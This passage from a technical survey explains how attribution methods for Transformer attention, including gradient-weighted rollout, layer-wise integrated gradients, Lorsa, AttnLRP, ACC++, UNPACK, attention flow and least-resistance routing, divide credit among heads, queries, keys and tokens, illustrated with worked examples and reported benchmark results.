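But removing the negative products before averaging also stops heads from cancelling each other out. In the two-head example, A gets 0.4 instead of 0.04. If the model has only two classes and their scores are negatives of each other, the gradients for the other class have the opposite sign, and A gets 0.36 as support for that class. The method would show A as strong evidence for both classes, although its net effect on either is small. A token that lowers the class score through every head gets zero, the same as a token that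 no head attends to. In a film review classified as positive, a criticism that lowered the score in this way looks the same on the map as a word that had no effect.

Chefer and colleagues tested both versions on ViT-Base, a Transformer that classifies images, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. The table gives results for the class the model predicted.

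| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance × attention weights | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Relevance × gradients (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights × gradients (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Using gradients instead of attention weights improves both results by a little over one point. This modest improvement suggests that weighting heads by gradients helps, but gradients also make the map specific to a class, so better merging may not explain all of it. Combining gradients with attention weights works about as well as combining them with relevance scores, which require a special calculation for every type of layer. None of the variants in the table keeps the negative products, so the test can't show whether dropping them helps.

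Chefer and colleagues report larger gains in models that combine images with text or pass information from an encoder to a decoder. They used the relevance maps to outline the objects that DETR, an object-detection model, found in images. The 2021 method reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for an adapted version of the 2020 method and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable results from any method, they excluded small objects and lowered the required overlap with the correct outline from 0.5 to 0.2. The two gradient methods also use different rules for attention between encoder and decoder, so the gap is weak evidence about how best to merge heads.

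Chefer and colleagues also compared scores from BERT with the passages that people had marked as the reasons for a film review's rating. Their method matched the marked passages better than the alternatives did at every cut-off from 10 to 80 tokens. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the masking tests, because the model may not use the same passages that people choose.

Another option is to learn the heads' weights from experiments, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did by removing parts of the input. This requires extra runs for each model, but it calibrates the weights against measured effects, whereas a gradient measures only the response to a very small change.

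### Keeping heads as separate nodes

A method can avoid merging heads at the start by giving each head's output its own node. Component graphs already do this, and Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, do it for token scores. Their method, layer-wise integrated gradients, divides a BERT layer into two steps. The first calculates what share of head $h$'s output at position $i$ came from each token $j$. The second calculates what share of the layer's final vector at $i$ came from each head, after the output matrix, the feed-forward network and the normalisations. If $a^h_{ij}$ and $m^h_i$ are these shares, the score for the pair of tokens is

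$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, m^h_i$$

Integrated gradients normally explains a single number, such as a logit. Suzuki and colleagues apply it to vectors by measuring how far the output vector moves as the inputs go from a baseline to their real values. They divide each contribution by the total, so the shares add up to 1 at both steps.

The shares can be negative, which preserves the opposition between heads. Suppose token A supplies everything that the two heads write, the baseline is zero and the second step is linear. The heads then contribute $0.8v$ and $-0.72v$ to a total of $0.08v$, so their shares are 10 and −9. These add up to 1 and make the conflict obvious, but shares can become enormous when the contributions nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues describe the same problem at residual connections, where two relevance scores can grow very large in opposite directions while their sum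 stays constant. They rescale the scores to prevent this.

Suzuki and colleagues compared the combined scores with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer, using 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. For each output token, they measured the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares. Two lists that give all the credit to different single tokens are 1.41 apart. The average distance was 0.214 when the baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the receiving token. The lowest average was 0.769 when the baseline was zero for the whole layer.

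They warn against comparing distances across baselines, because the baseline also affects the scale. The difference probably also comes from how the two calculations treat the receiving token. When every position starts with the receiving token's vector, that token doesn't change along the path, so it gets no credit in either calculation. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation also credits the token for what the residual connection carries over, but the second step of the combined calculation holds that vector fixed and divides only the heads' contributions. When Suzuki and colleagues added an estimate of the token's own share to both calculations, the best distance was 0.784. The close agreement therefore applies to how the method divides credit among the other tokens, not to how much the token keeps of itself.

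Keeping the heads separate makes the graph much larger. For a fourteen-token sentence, merging the heads gives 14 × 14 = 196 edges per layer, while keeping BERT-base's twelve heads separate gives 2,352 edges from tokens to head outputs and another 168 from head outputs to the next layer. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because each integral uses 32 steps. With one integral per head and output position, the attention step alone takes 64,512 gradient evaluations for this sentence across twelve layers, although a computer can process many of them together.

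Suzuki and colleagues tested only BERT-base because the method takes so much computation. They also didn't check the scores by removing tokens or heads. The agreement they found is between two uses of integrated gradients, so both could be wrong in the same way. This risk is greater because the path between baseline and input passes through vectors that don't normally occur in the model.

### One head, several jobs

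Keeping heads separate helps only if a head is a meaningful unit. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that it often isn't. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also complete acronyms, copy tokens and help to choose a larger number. In one study the paper cites, attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90 per cent of them.

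Several heads can also share one job, because the layer adds their outputs and training rewards only the final prediction. Two heads could each supply half of a vector, and later components would receive the same sum as if one head had written all of it. He et al. call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that represent more features than there are neurons. Other researchers built a small model to show that this is possible, in which two heads carried out five separate jobs between them.

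An edge for a single head can therefore still combine unrelated information, and one operation may be split across several edges. Removing one head of a group may also have little effect if the others supply enough of the same vector. This differs from self-repair because the other heads don't have to change their behaviour.

### Finer units for attention

One way to find smaller units is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to infer what each represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's activation is a linear function of the attention output plus a constant. One can divide the linear part among heads and source tokens.

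He and colleagues report that such divisions revealed features to which several heads contributed, both in their own earlier work and in that of Kissane and colleagues. If the features are real units of the model's computation, this is evidence that a single job can be spread across heads. But the autoencoder breaks up only the output. Each head that contributes to a feature has its own attention pattern, and the autoencoder doesn't provide a single pattern that explains where the feature's information came from.

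Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads. Each Lorsa head reads one number from every token and writes in one fixed direction. Its activation at position $i$ and the output of the replacement layer are

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \mathrm{top}\,K} z^h_i\, w^h_o$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the Lorsa head's own attention weight, $w^h_v$ the direction it reads and $w^h_o$ the direction it writes. Only the $K$ heads with the highest activations contribute at each position. He and colleagues trained the replacement to predict the original layer's output from the same input. Because each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, a token's contribution to it is a single positive or negative number, and there is no need to choose between ways of measuring a vector.

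They trained replacements for every layer of two models, using 800 million tokens for each.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original attention parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

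About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to work spread across several original heads. In Pythia, for example, a Lorsa head that predicts "you" after an earlier phrase containing "you" drew almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both original heads continue repeated phrases in general, so the Lorsa head is more specific than either. Most Lorsa heads apparently belong mainly to one original head, but an original head can contain many of them.

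In Llama, He and colleagues found heads that specialise in arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. The only number that fits all three is 36. Three more heads do the same for the second number. Merging the first three heads into one edge from "36" would show that the number mattered but not how the model represented it.

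He and colleagues tested whether Lorsa's units were easier to understand than sparse autoencoder features by automatically scoring how well a written explanation fit each one. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and about the same in fifteen. Both methods scored worse in later layers. Lorsa's main advantage is therefore the attention pattern it gives each unit, rather than easier interpretation.

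Lorsa uses eight times as many attention parameters as the original, and the replacements for all 32 layers of Llama total about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model. It was trained on short texts, of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama, so its heads may miss behaviour that depends on longer contexts.

A replacement can predict the output well without computing it in the same way as the original. Its training compares only summed outputs, so it does little to preserve two original heads that nearly always cancel. If they write $0.8v$ and $-0.72v$, the replacement could represent both with one head that writes $0.08v$. He and colleagues did find a Lorsa head that suppresses copying, so the method can recover units that lower a prediction, but this doesn't show that it recovers every opposing pair.

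Lorsa also simplifies what heads read and write much more than how they select positions. When He and colleagues shortened the queries and keys, the replacement predicted the original output much less accurately, so they kept both at their original length of 64 numbers in Pythia and 128 in Llama. To save parameters, each group of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads shares one set of query and key matrices. The heads in a group often have related functions, but in some groups they have no clear connection in meaning, so one attention pattern can still be used for several unrelated functions.

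## Queries and keys: tracing why a head looked where it did

Most of the methods described so far hold the attention weights fixed, so they can trace what a head copied but not what made it attend to one position rather than another.

In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", fixing the attention weights hides the most important connection, which runs from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers form these queries at the final "to", where the S-Inhibition heads write, but they copy the name from the stream at "Mary". A method that follows only the copied content goes straight from the Name Movers to "Mary" and misses the S-Inhibition heads, even though replacing those heads' outputs was enough to reverse which name the model scored higher.

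Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe the same problem in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With their earlier method, which fixed the attention weights, they found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. The model evidently copied the name, but the connection doesn't explain how it found the right position to copy from.

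### The score as a sum over pairs

Ignoring bias terms, the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax is

$$z_{ij} = x_i\,\Omega\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised streams at the two positions, written as row vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d_h$ is the length of a query. With the normalisation scale frozen, each stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote. If $c_{a,i}$ is the contribution of component $a$ at position $i$, multiplying out gives

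$$z_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b c_{a,i}\,\Omega\,c_{b,j}^{\top}$$

Each term pairs a vector at the attending position with a vector at the position it attends to. For example, one term pairs an S-Inhibition head's output at "to" with the embedding at "Mary". A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small reads the embedding and the outputs of 108 heads and nine feed-forward layers, 118 vectors in all, so a single score has 118², or 13,924, such terms.

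The sum is exact for the observed run, but it assigns credit to pairs of components. Each term is zero if either of its vectors is zero, so any method that credits components individually has to choose how to split the term between the query side and the key side, and nothing in the model determines that split.

### Competition and saturation

The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. Suppose a Name Mover at "to" can attend only to "Mary" and the first "John". Other components together give both names a score of 2, and an S-Inhibition head then subtracts 3 from the score of "John". The scores are now 2 and −1, and the weight on "Mary" rises from 0.5 to 0.953. Breaking down the score of "Mary" can't explain this rise, because the S-Inhibition head contributed nothing to that score. Breaking down a score can also make a component seem to matter when it doesn't,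 since a component that adds the same amount to every score changes none of the weights.

Gradients account for competition between positions, but they become very small when one position has nearly all the weight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* gives the derivative of a weight $\alpha_i$ as $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ with respect to its own score and $-\alpha_i\alpha_j$ with respect to the score of another position $j$. The first derivative is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a weight of 0.999.

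Suppose a head gives one of two positions a weight of 0.999, and one component supplies 10 points of that position's score. The gradient predicts that removing the component would lower the weight by about 0.01, but the weight would actually fall to 0.04. When a head is saturated in this way, the gradient attributes almost no effect to the component that determined where the head attends. Gradient estimates of activation patching need correcting for the same reason.

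### Relevance rules for products and softmax

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance back through the attention calculation in three steps. A head's output is a product of attention weights and values, so each side receives half of the relevance. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(z_{ij}) = z_{ij}\Big(R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij}\sum_k R(\alpha_{ik})\Big)$$

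Finally, each score is a product of a query and a key, which again receive half each.

In the example with scores of 2 and −1, suppose the head's output has a relevance of 1 and "John" has a value vector of zero. The value at "Mary" and the weight on "Mary" each receive 0.5. Of the weight's 0.5, the softmax rule passes only 0.047 to the score of "Mary" and 0.024 to the score of "John". The remaining 0.429 goes to the bias term that Achtibat and colleagues allow for the softmax.

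The score of "John" receives positive relevance because its low value helped "Mary", so the rule does account for competition. But after the split between queries and keys, the S-Inhibition head receives a relevance of only 0.036, although removing it would nearly halve the head's output. *A Close Look* shows that this happens because the softmax rule is the same as gradient × input, which underestimates contributions in saturated heads. The relevance values also change when the same constant is added to both scores, even though the attention weights do not. Adding 10 changes the relevance of the two scores to 0.285 and −0.213.

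You and colleagues also criticise splitting the result into equal halves. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 by multiplying the first two numbers first, the rule divides the result of 24 into shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any of the three numbers to zero would reduce the result to zero.

They tested this on two small image classifiers that had the same weights and used attention without a softmax, so the order of multiplication didn't affect the output. The two models computed the same function, but their relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79. This test isn't possible in an ordinary Transformer because the softmax fixes the order.

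In the BERT comparison described earlier, LRP with frozen attention weights matched the effects of masking tokens much better than AttnLRP on short film reviews, but hardly better on long ones. You et al. then froze the weights in only some layers, and the agreement improved most in the middle and later layers. When they removed tokens in order of relevance, however, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on the long ones (6.36 against 6.75). These results suggest that a poor estimate of the contribution of queries and keys can be worse than leaving it out, though they don't show that queries and keys are unimportant.

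AttnLRP also adds up the relevance of each query and key over all their interactions, so it doesn't show which feature of the query matched which feature of the key.

### A few directions per head

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, look for that match in the head's own weights. They use a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix $\Omega$ as a sum of simple matrices. In GPT-2 small there are 64 of these per head, and the score becomes

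$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term matches one direction, $u_k$, at the attending position with one direction, $v_k$, at the other position, and $\sigma_k$ sets the weight of the match.

For any particular score, most of the 64 terms are small or cancel out. Franco and Crovella take the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and treat it as noise. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four would add up to zero, leaving 6 and 3 as the signal. Usually no more than 20 terms remain, and often only two or three. Franco and Crovella found that similarly few terms remain on ordinary text, not just on sentences about two people and a gift.

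The number of terms each head uses fits what is known about the heads. Previous Token Head 4.11 mostly uses one, perhaps because recognising a neighbouring position requires little information. S-Inhibition head 8.6 regularly uses about six. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 uses many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

To trace a connection, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along the directions in the signal. They keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70 per cent of the total, then repeat the procedure from each. When they used all 64 terms for Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0, many earlier heads had high scores and the known connections weren't visible. With only the signal terms, head 8.6 stood out for both Name Movers.

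They traced 256 prompts this way and kept the most frequent connections. In the resulting graph, 52 per cent of the heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the graph included 69 per cent of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may also contribute to the task. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into two heads of the known circuit.

Interventions support many of the connections. Removing a signal from the earlier head's output usually reduced the correct name's lead, and adding a second copy of the signal usually increased it. These changes typically altered the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1 per cent, so the signals matter far more than their size would suggest.

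The method leaves out feed-forward layers, attention to the first token, and any head that gives no single position more than half of its weight. It also breaks down the score of one position without considering the scores of other positions, so in the example above, the S-Inhibition head would get no credit for the attention to "Mary". But head 8.6 did stand out in GPT-2 small, so it presumably affects the score of the attended name as well.

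### From the score to the weight

A later version of the method, ACC++, evaluates the effect on the attention weight itself. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start by pairing every earlier component with each of the head's directions. Each pair contributes to the score of every position the head could attend to, and these contributions add up exactly to the full set of scores.

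They then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each combination affects the weight after the softmax. The integration path includes the part where the weight was still changing, so saturation is less of a problem. They remove the combinations with the highest estimates one at a time, recalculating the weight after each, until it falls below a threshold. The removed combinations become the connections in the graph. They do this separately for the query side and the key side.

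In the example, the S-Inhibition head contributes 0 to the score of "Mary" and −3 to the score of "John". If the path starts with both scores at zero, this head gets all the credit for raising the weight on "Mary" from 0.5 to 0.953, and the components that added 2 to both scores get none.

The graphs are much smaller than those of ACC, the previous version, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. The table gives average graph sizes for indirect object identification.

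| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the matrix that compares two tokens changes with the distance between them. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors instead, which lets them use a single matrix for each head.

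The results show why the reason for a head's attention can matter. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover 9.9 received very different signals depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to". When the correct name came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure. An attention graph would have a similar edge into "to" in both cases.

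A language model wrote those labels after seeing the texts where each signal was strongest. The labels reliably distinguished such texts from random ones for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate, and the low figure for the largest model raises doubts about how readable the graphs would be for even larger models.

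ACC++ can identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused that layer to write it. The graph also depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues set with a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. Removing a signal that causes a head's attention may redirect the head without changing the model's prediction, though they found that removing selected signals often affected performance on the task.

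### Pairs of learned features

Kamath and colleagues take directions from sparse autoencoders that they trained on the residual stream at every layer, rather than from each head's weights. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, plus terms for the autoencoders' biases and errors. Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

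Large models have too many heads to inspect in full, so Kamath and colleagues first identify which heads carried a connection of interest. For a connection between features in adjacent layers, they calculate each head's "head loading" by multiplying its attention weight by how strongly its value and output matrices convert the first feature into the second. Autoencoders at every layer keep this calculation manageable, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers a connection spans.

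For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the score calculations of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, much like the self-repair described earlier.

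An attention score can combine several independent matches. If the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the heads that find "Sue" match a query feature for "Mary" with a key feature for the token after "Mary". They also match features for the names of aunts and uncles, which are present at both positions. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other adds little to the score, so no single pair of features can account for it.

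Another prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and the model answers "Yes". If the question says red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found strong connections from "banana" in both cases, but different heads carried them. In one group of heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score, and "red" lowered it. In the other group, the effects were reversed. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Which heads attended to "banana" explained the difference between the answers more clearly than what those heads copied from it.

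This is good causal evidence for the examples, but Kamath and colleagues chose them as case studies in one model and didn't measure how often the method fails. The method breaks down attention scores, not attention weights. It lists contributions at every position, including negative ones, but someone has to search them to find out why the head ignored a competing position. Rotary embeddings add positional information that isn't in the residual stream. The autoencoders' errors can hide part of the explanation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they obscured how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

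### UNPACK

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the original model without autoencoders, requires only one run, and traces through feed-forward layers as well as attention. It assumes that the residual stream is a sum of contributions that each later component reads linearly, with the normalisation scale frozen. It also assumes that attention and feed-forward layers both have the form $\phi(S)\,U$, where the function $\phi$ turns scores $S$ into weights on a set of values $U$.

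In attention, $S$ contains the query-key scores, $\phi$ is the softmax, and $U$ contains the transformed value vectors. In a feed-forward layer, $S$ contains the input to each neuron, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U$ contains the vector that each neuron writes. UNPACK works backwards from the prediction:

1. Give each component credit for its contribution to the logit, or to the difference between two logits.
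2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attends to, and a feed-forward layer's credit among its neurons, according to what each one added to the output.
3. Split the credit of each attended position into equal thirds for the query, key and value. Divide each third among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to that input. For a neuron, divide its credit among the components that contributed to its input.
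4. Repeat from step 2 for those components until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

The query's third of the credit continues at the attending position, while the key and value thirds continue at the position it attends to. Credit can therefore pass from the Name Movers back to the S-Inhibition heads at "to".

Chen and colleagues never divide by less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which avoids enormous shares when contributions nearly cancel. Without a lower limit, the token scores were no better than chance on 15 test prompts. Multipliers of 0.2 or more gave similar results.

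The split into thirds is harder to justify. Neither of Chen and colleagues' two assumptions implies that queries, keys and values should get equal credit, although the researchers write that the credit follows from those assumptions alone. The table shows how three methods would divide a credit of 1 in the earlier example.

| Method | Value | Query | Key | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
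| AttnLRP | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.429 |
| UNPACK | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

UNPACK avoids losing credit in saturated heads because it doesn't use the softmax derivative. But it divides the query's third of the credit based only on contributions to the score of "Mary". In this example, the S-Inhibition head would still get no credit, because it only lowered the score of "John".

### How well UNPACK matches interventions

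Chen and colleagues first tested how strongly one component communicates with later ones. For attention, they measured how much a component's contributions to a later head's scores vary between positions. This measure ignores any amount added equally to every position. They then compared these strengths with how much the model's prediction error rose when they ablated the corresponding connections. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

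The comparison within layers is demanding because a general difference between early and late components can't produce the correlation. But Chen and colleagues calculate the strengths before the backward recursion begins, so these results don't test the equal thirds.

A second test started the recursion at heads in the circuit for "Mary" and "John" and ranked the earlier heads that received credit through each branch. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head in each group over 100 prompts. The percentages show how often the group appeared when layer-0 heads were left out.

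| Connection | Branch | Found | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | Value | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Previous Token to Induction | Key | 98% | 3 | 7 |

UNPACK also distinguished between queries and keys. The S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 in the Name Movers' queries but only 10 in their keys, where they appeared 48 per cent of the time. This agrees with earlier path-patching results, although UNPACK used no interventions.

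Leaving out layer 0 makes the results look better, and Chen and colleagues justify it with the comparison to control prompts described earlier. When they traced credit back from the Name Movers, five layer-0 heads together received an average of 55 per cent of it on the original prompts and 61 per cent on the control prompts, which had three different names. S-Inhibition head 8.6 received only 1.5 per cent on the original prompts, but its share fell to 0.6 per cent on the controls.

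Such controls aren't always available. Chen and colleagues had no matched prompt without the task when they studied another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The groups of components that earlier interventions identified had median ranks between 4 and 10, or between 2 and 3.5 with layer 0 left out. This supports the known circuit, but someone looking for an unknown circuit couldn't assume that layer 0 was irrelevant.

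Following queries and keys doesn't clearly improve the ranking of input tokens. Chen and colleagues set token embeddings to zero in 300 ordinary sentences, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, while Information Flow Routes, which follows only the values, scored 0.084. AttnLRP scored 0.066, and LRP with frozen attention weights scored 0.049.

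A more specific test measured the suppression of "John" under each method. On control prompts, UNPACK gave a name in the position of the second "John" 23.9 per cent of the positive credit for predicting itself and 8.7 per cent for predicting an unrelated name. The difference is the credit for copying. In the original task, the second "John" received only 7.3 per cent of the credit for predicting "John", so suppression had removed all the credit for copying. It removed 89 per cent with AttnLRP and 67 per cent with frozen weights. Freezing the weights probably reveals part of the suppression because the observed weights already reflect it. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much credit should disappear, so a higher percentage doesn't show that a method is more accurate.

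## Combining layers: sums over all routes, maximum flow and the single best route

Most of the credit rules described so far divide the output of one layer at a time. To score an input token for the whole model, a method must combine the tables of shares from all the layers. It can add up the credit along every route from the token to the output, calculate the maximum flow the routes could carry together, or keep only the best route. These methods can rank tokens differently from the same tables. In decoders, methods that use every route often measure little more than how early a token appears.

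### Three scores from one graph

Abnar and Zuidema proposed both rollout and attention flow. Rollout treats each edge of the attention graph as a proportion. If 30 per cent of token 3's vector comes from token 2, and 75 per cent of token 2's vector in the layer below was its own, the route along both edges carries 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. A token's score is the sum of these products over all its routes. Multiplying the tables of all $L$ layers gives exactly this sum:

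$$R = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$$

Here $W_\ell$ is the table of attention weights for layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads and adjusted by the half-and-half rule. Row $i$ of $R$ contains the scores of all input tokens for position $i$.

Attention flow treats each edge as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. A maximum-flow algorithm finds a route with spare capacity and sends as much flow through it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows. It repeats this, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room, until no more can reach the output. An input token's score is the total flow from it that reaches the output. Adding up what each route could carry alone can overstate this total, because routes may share edges.

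*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) treats each edge as an electrical resistor whose resistance is 1 divided by the edge's weight. A route's resistance is the sum of the resistances of its edges. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its best route, and the method ignores the token's other routes.

A decoder with three tokens and two identical layers is enough to compare the scores. Token 1 can attend only to itself, token 2 divides its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The half-and-half rule turns these into

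$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

Six routes lead from the input to token 3 after the second layer.

| Route | Edge weights | Product | Narrowest edge | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 3 | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 7.33 |
| 1 → 3 → 3 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 11.67 |
| 2 → 2 → 3 | 0.75, 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 4.67 |
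| 2 → 3 → 3 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 3.33 |

For each source token, rollout adds the products of the weights along each route. Flow adds the capacity of each route's narrowest edge, which works here because no two routes from the same token share an edge. Least resistance uses only the smallest number in the last column.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
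|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Least resistance | 0.136 | 0.214 | 0.3 |

Rollout ranks token 2 first because its two routes together outweigh token 3's only route. Maximum flow scores the two tokens equally, and least resistance ranks token 3 first. The methods can also differ on which of a token's routes matters most. For token 1, the direct route has the largest product, but the detour through token 2 has the lowest resistance, because a single edge of 0.1 adds 10 to the direct route's resistance. The graph doesn't show which score is right, so the only way to choose is to compare the scores with the effects of changing the input.

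The three methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. For one output position, rollout needs about $n^2$ multiplications per layer for $n$ tokens, so its computation in a model with $d$ layers grows as $dn^2$, the figure that Abnar and Zuidema give. They put flow at $d^2n^4$. Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. The computation for least resistance grows at the same rate as for rollout. Its algorithm starts at the answer and moves down one layer at a time, recording the path of least resistance onwards from each position. On short Wikipedia passages, Jin and colleagues measured 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for rollout and 1.3 milliseconds for least resistance, and estimated 73 seconds for flow.

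### The original test of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema compared their scores with a deletion test in the six-layer model they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the scores for [CLS], the position from which the model predicts, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

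| Score taken at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, both methods match the deletion results far better than that layer's attention weights. By then every position contains a mixture of tokens, so attending to a position no longer means attending to the word that was originally there. But at least in this model, rollout over all six layers does only slightly better than the attention weights from the first layer, where positions still correspond to words.

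The first column also gives a reason for caution about the half-and-half rule. Rollout and flow are identical there, and they differ from the attention weights only in the extra credit assigned to [CLS] itself. That change lowers the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

The correlations were much weaker in a larger pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 film reviews, comparing the scores with gradients instead of deletions. At the top layer, the correlations were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The switch to gradients doesn't explain the drop, since the correlations with gradients in the six-layer model were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

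### GlobEnc: the same multiplication with better tables

Rollout can fail because its tables are wrong or because multiplying them is the wrong way to combine them. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) kept the multiplication and changed the tables. It started from Kobayashi and colleagues' division of BERT's attention block into vectors from each token, and added the second residual connection and second normalisation in each layer. It left out the feed-forward network's output because the network's activation function prevents an exact split, although that output still affects the scale of the second normalisation.

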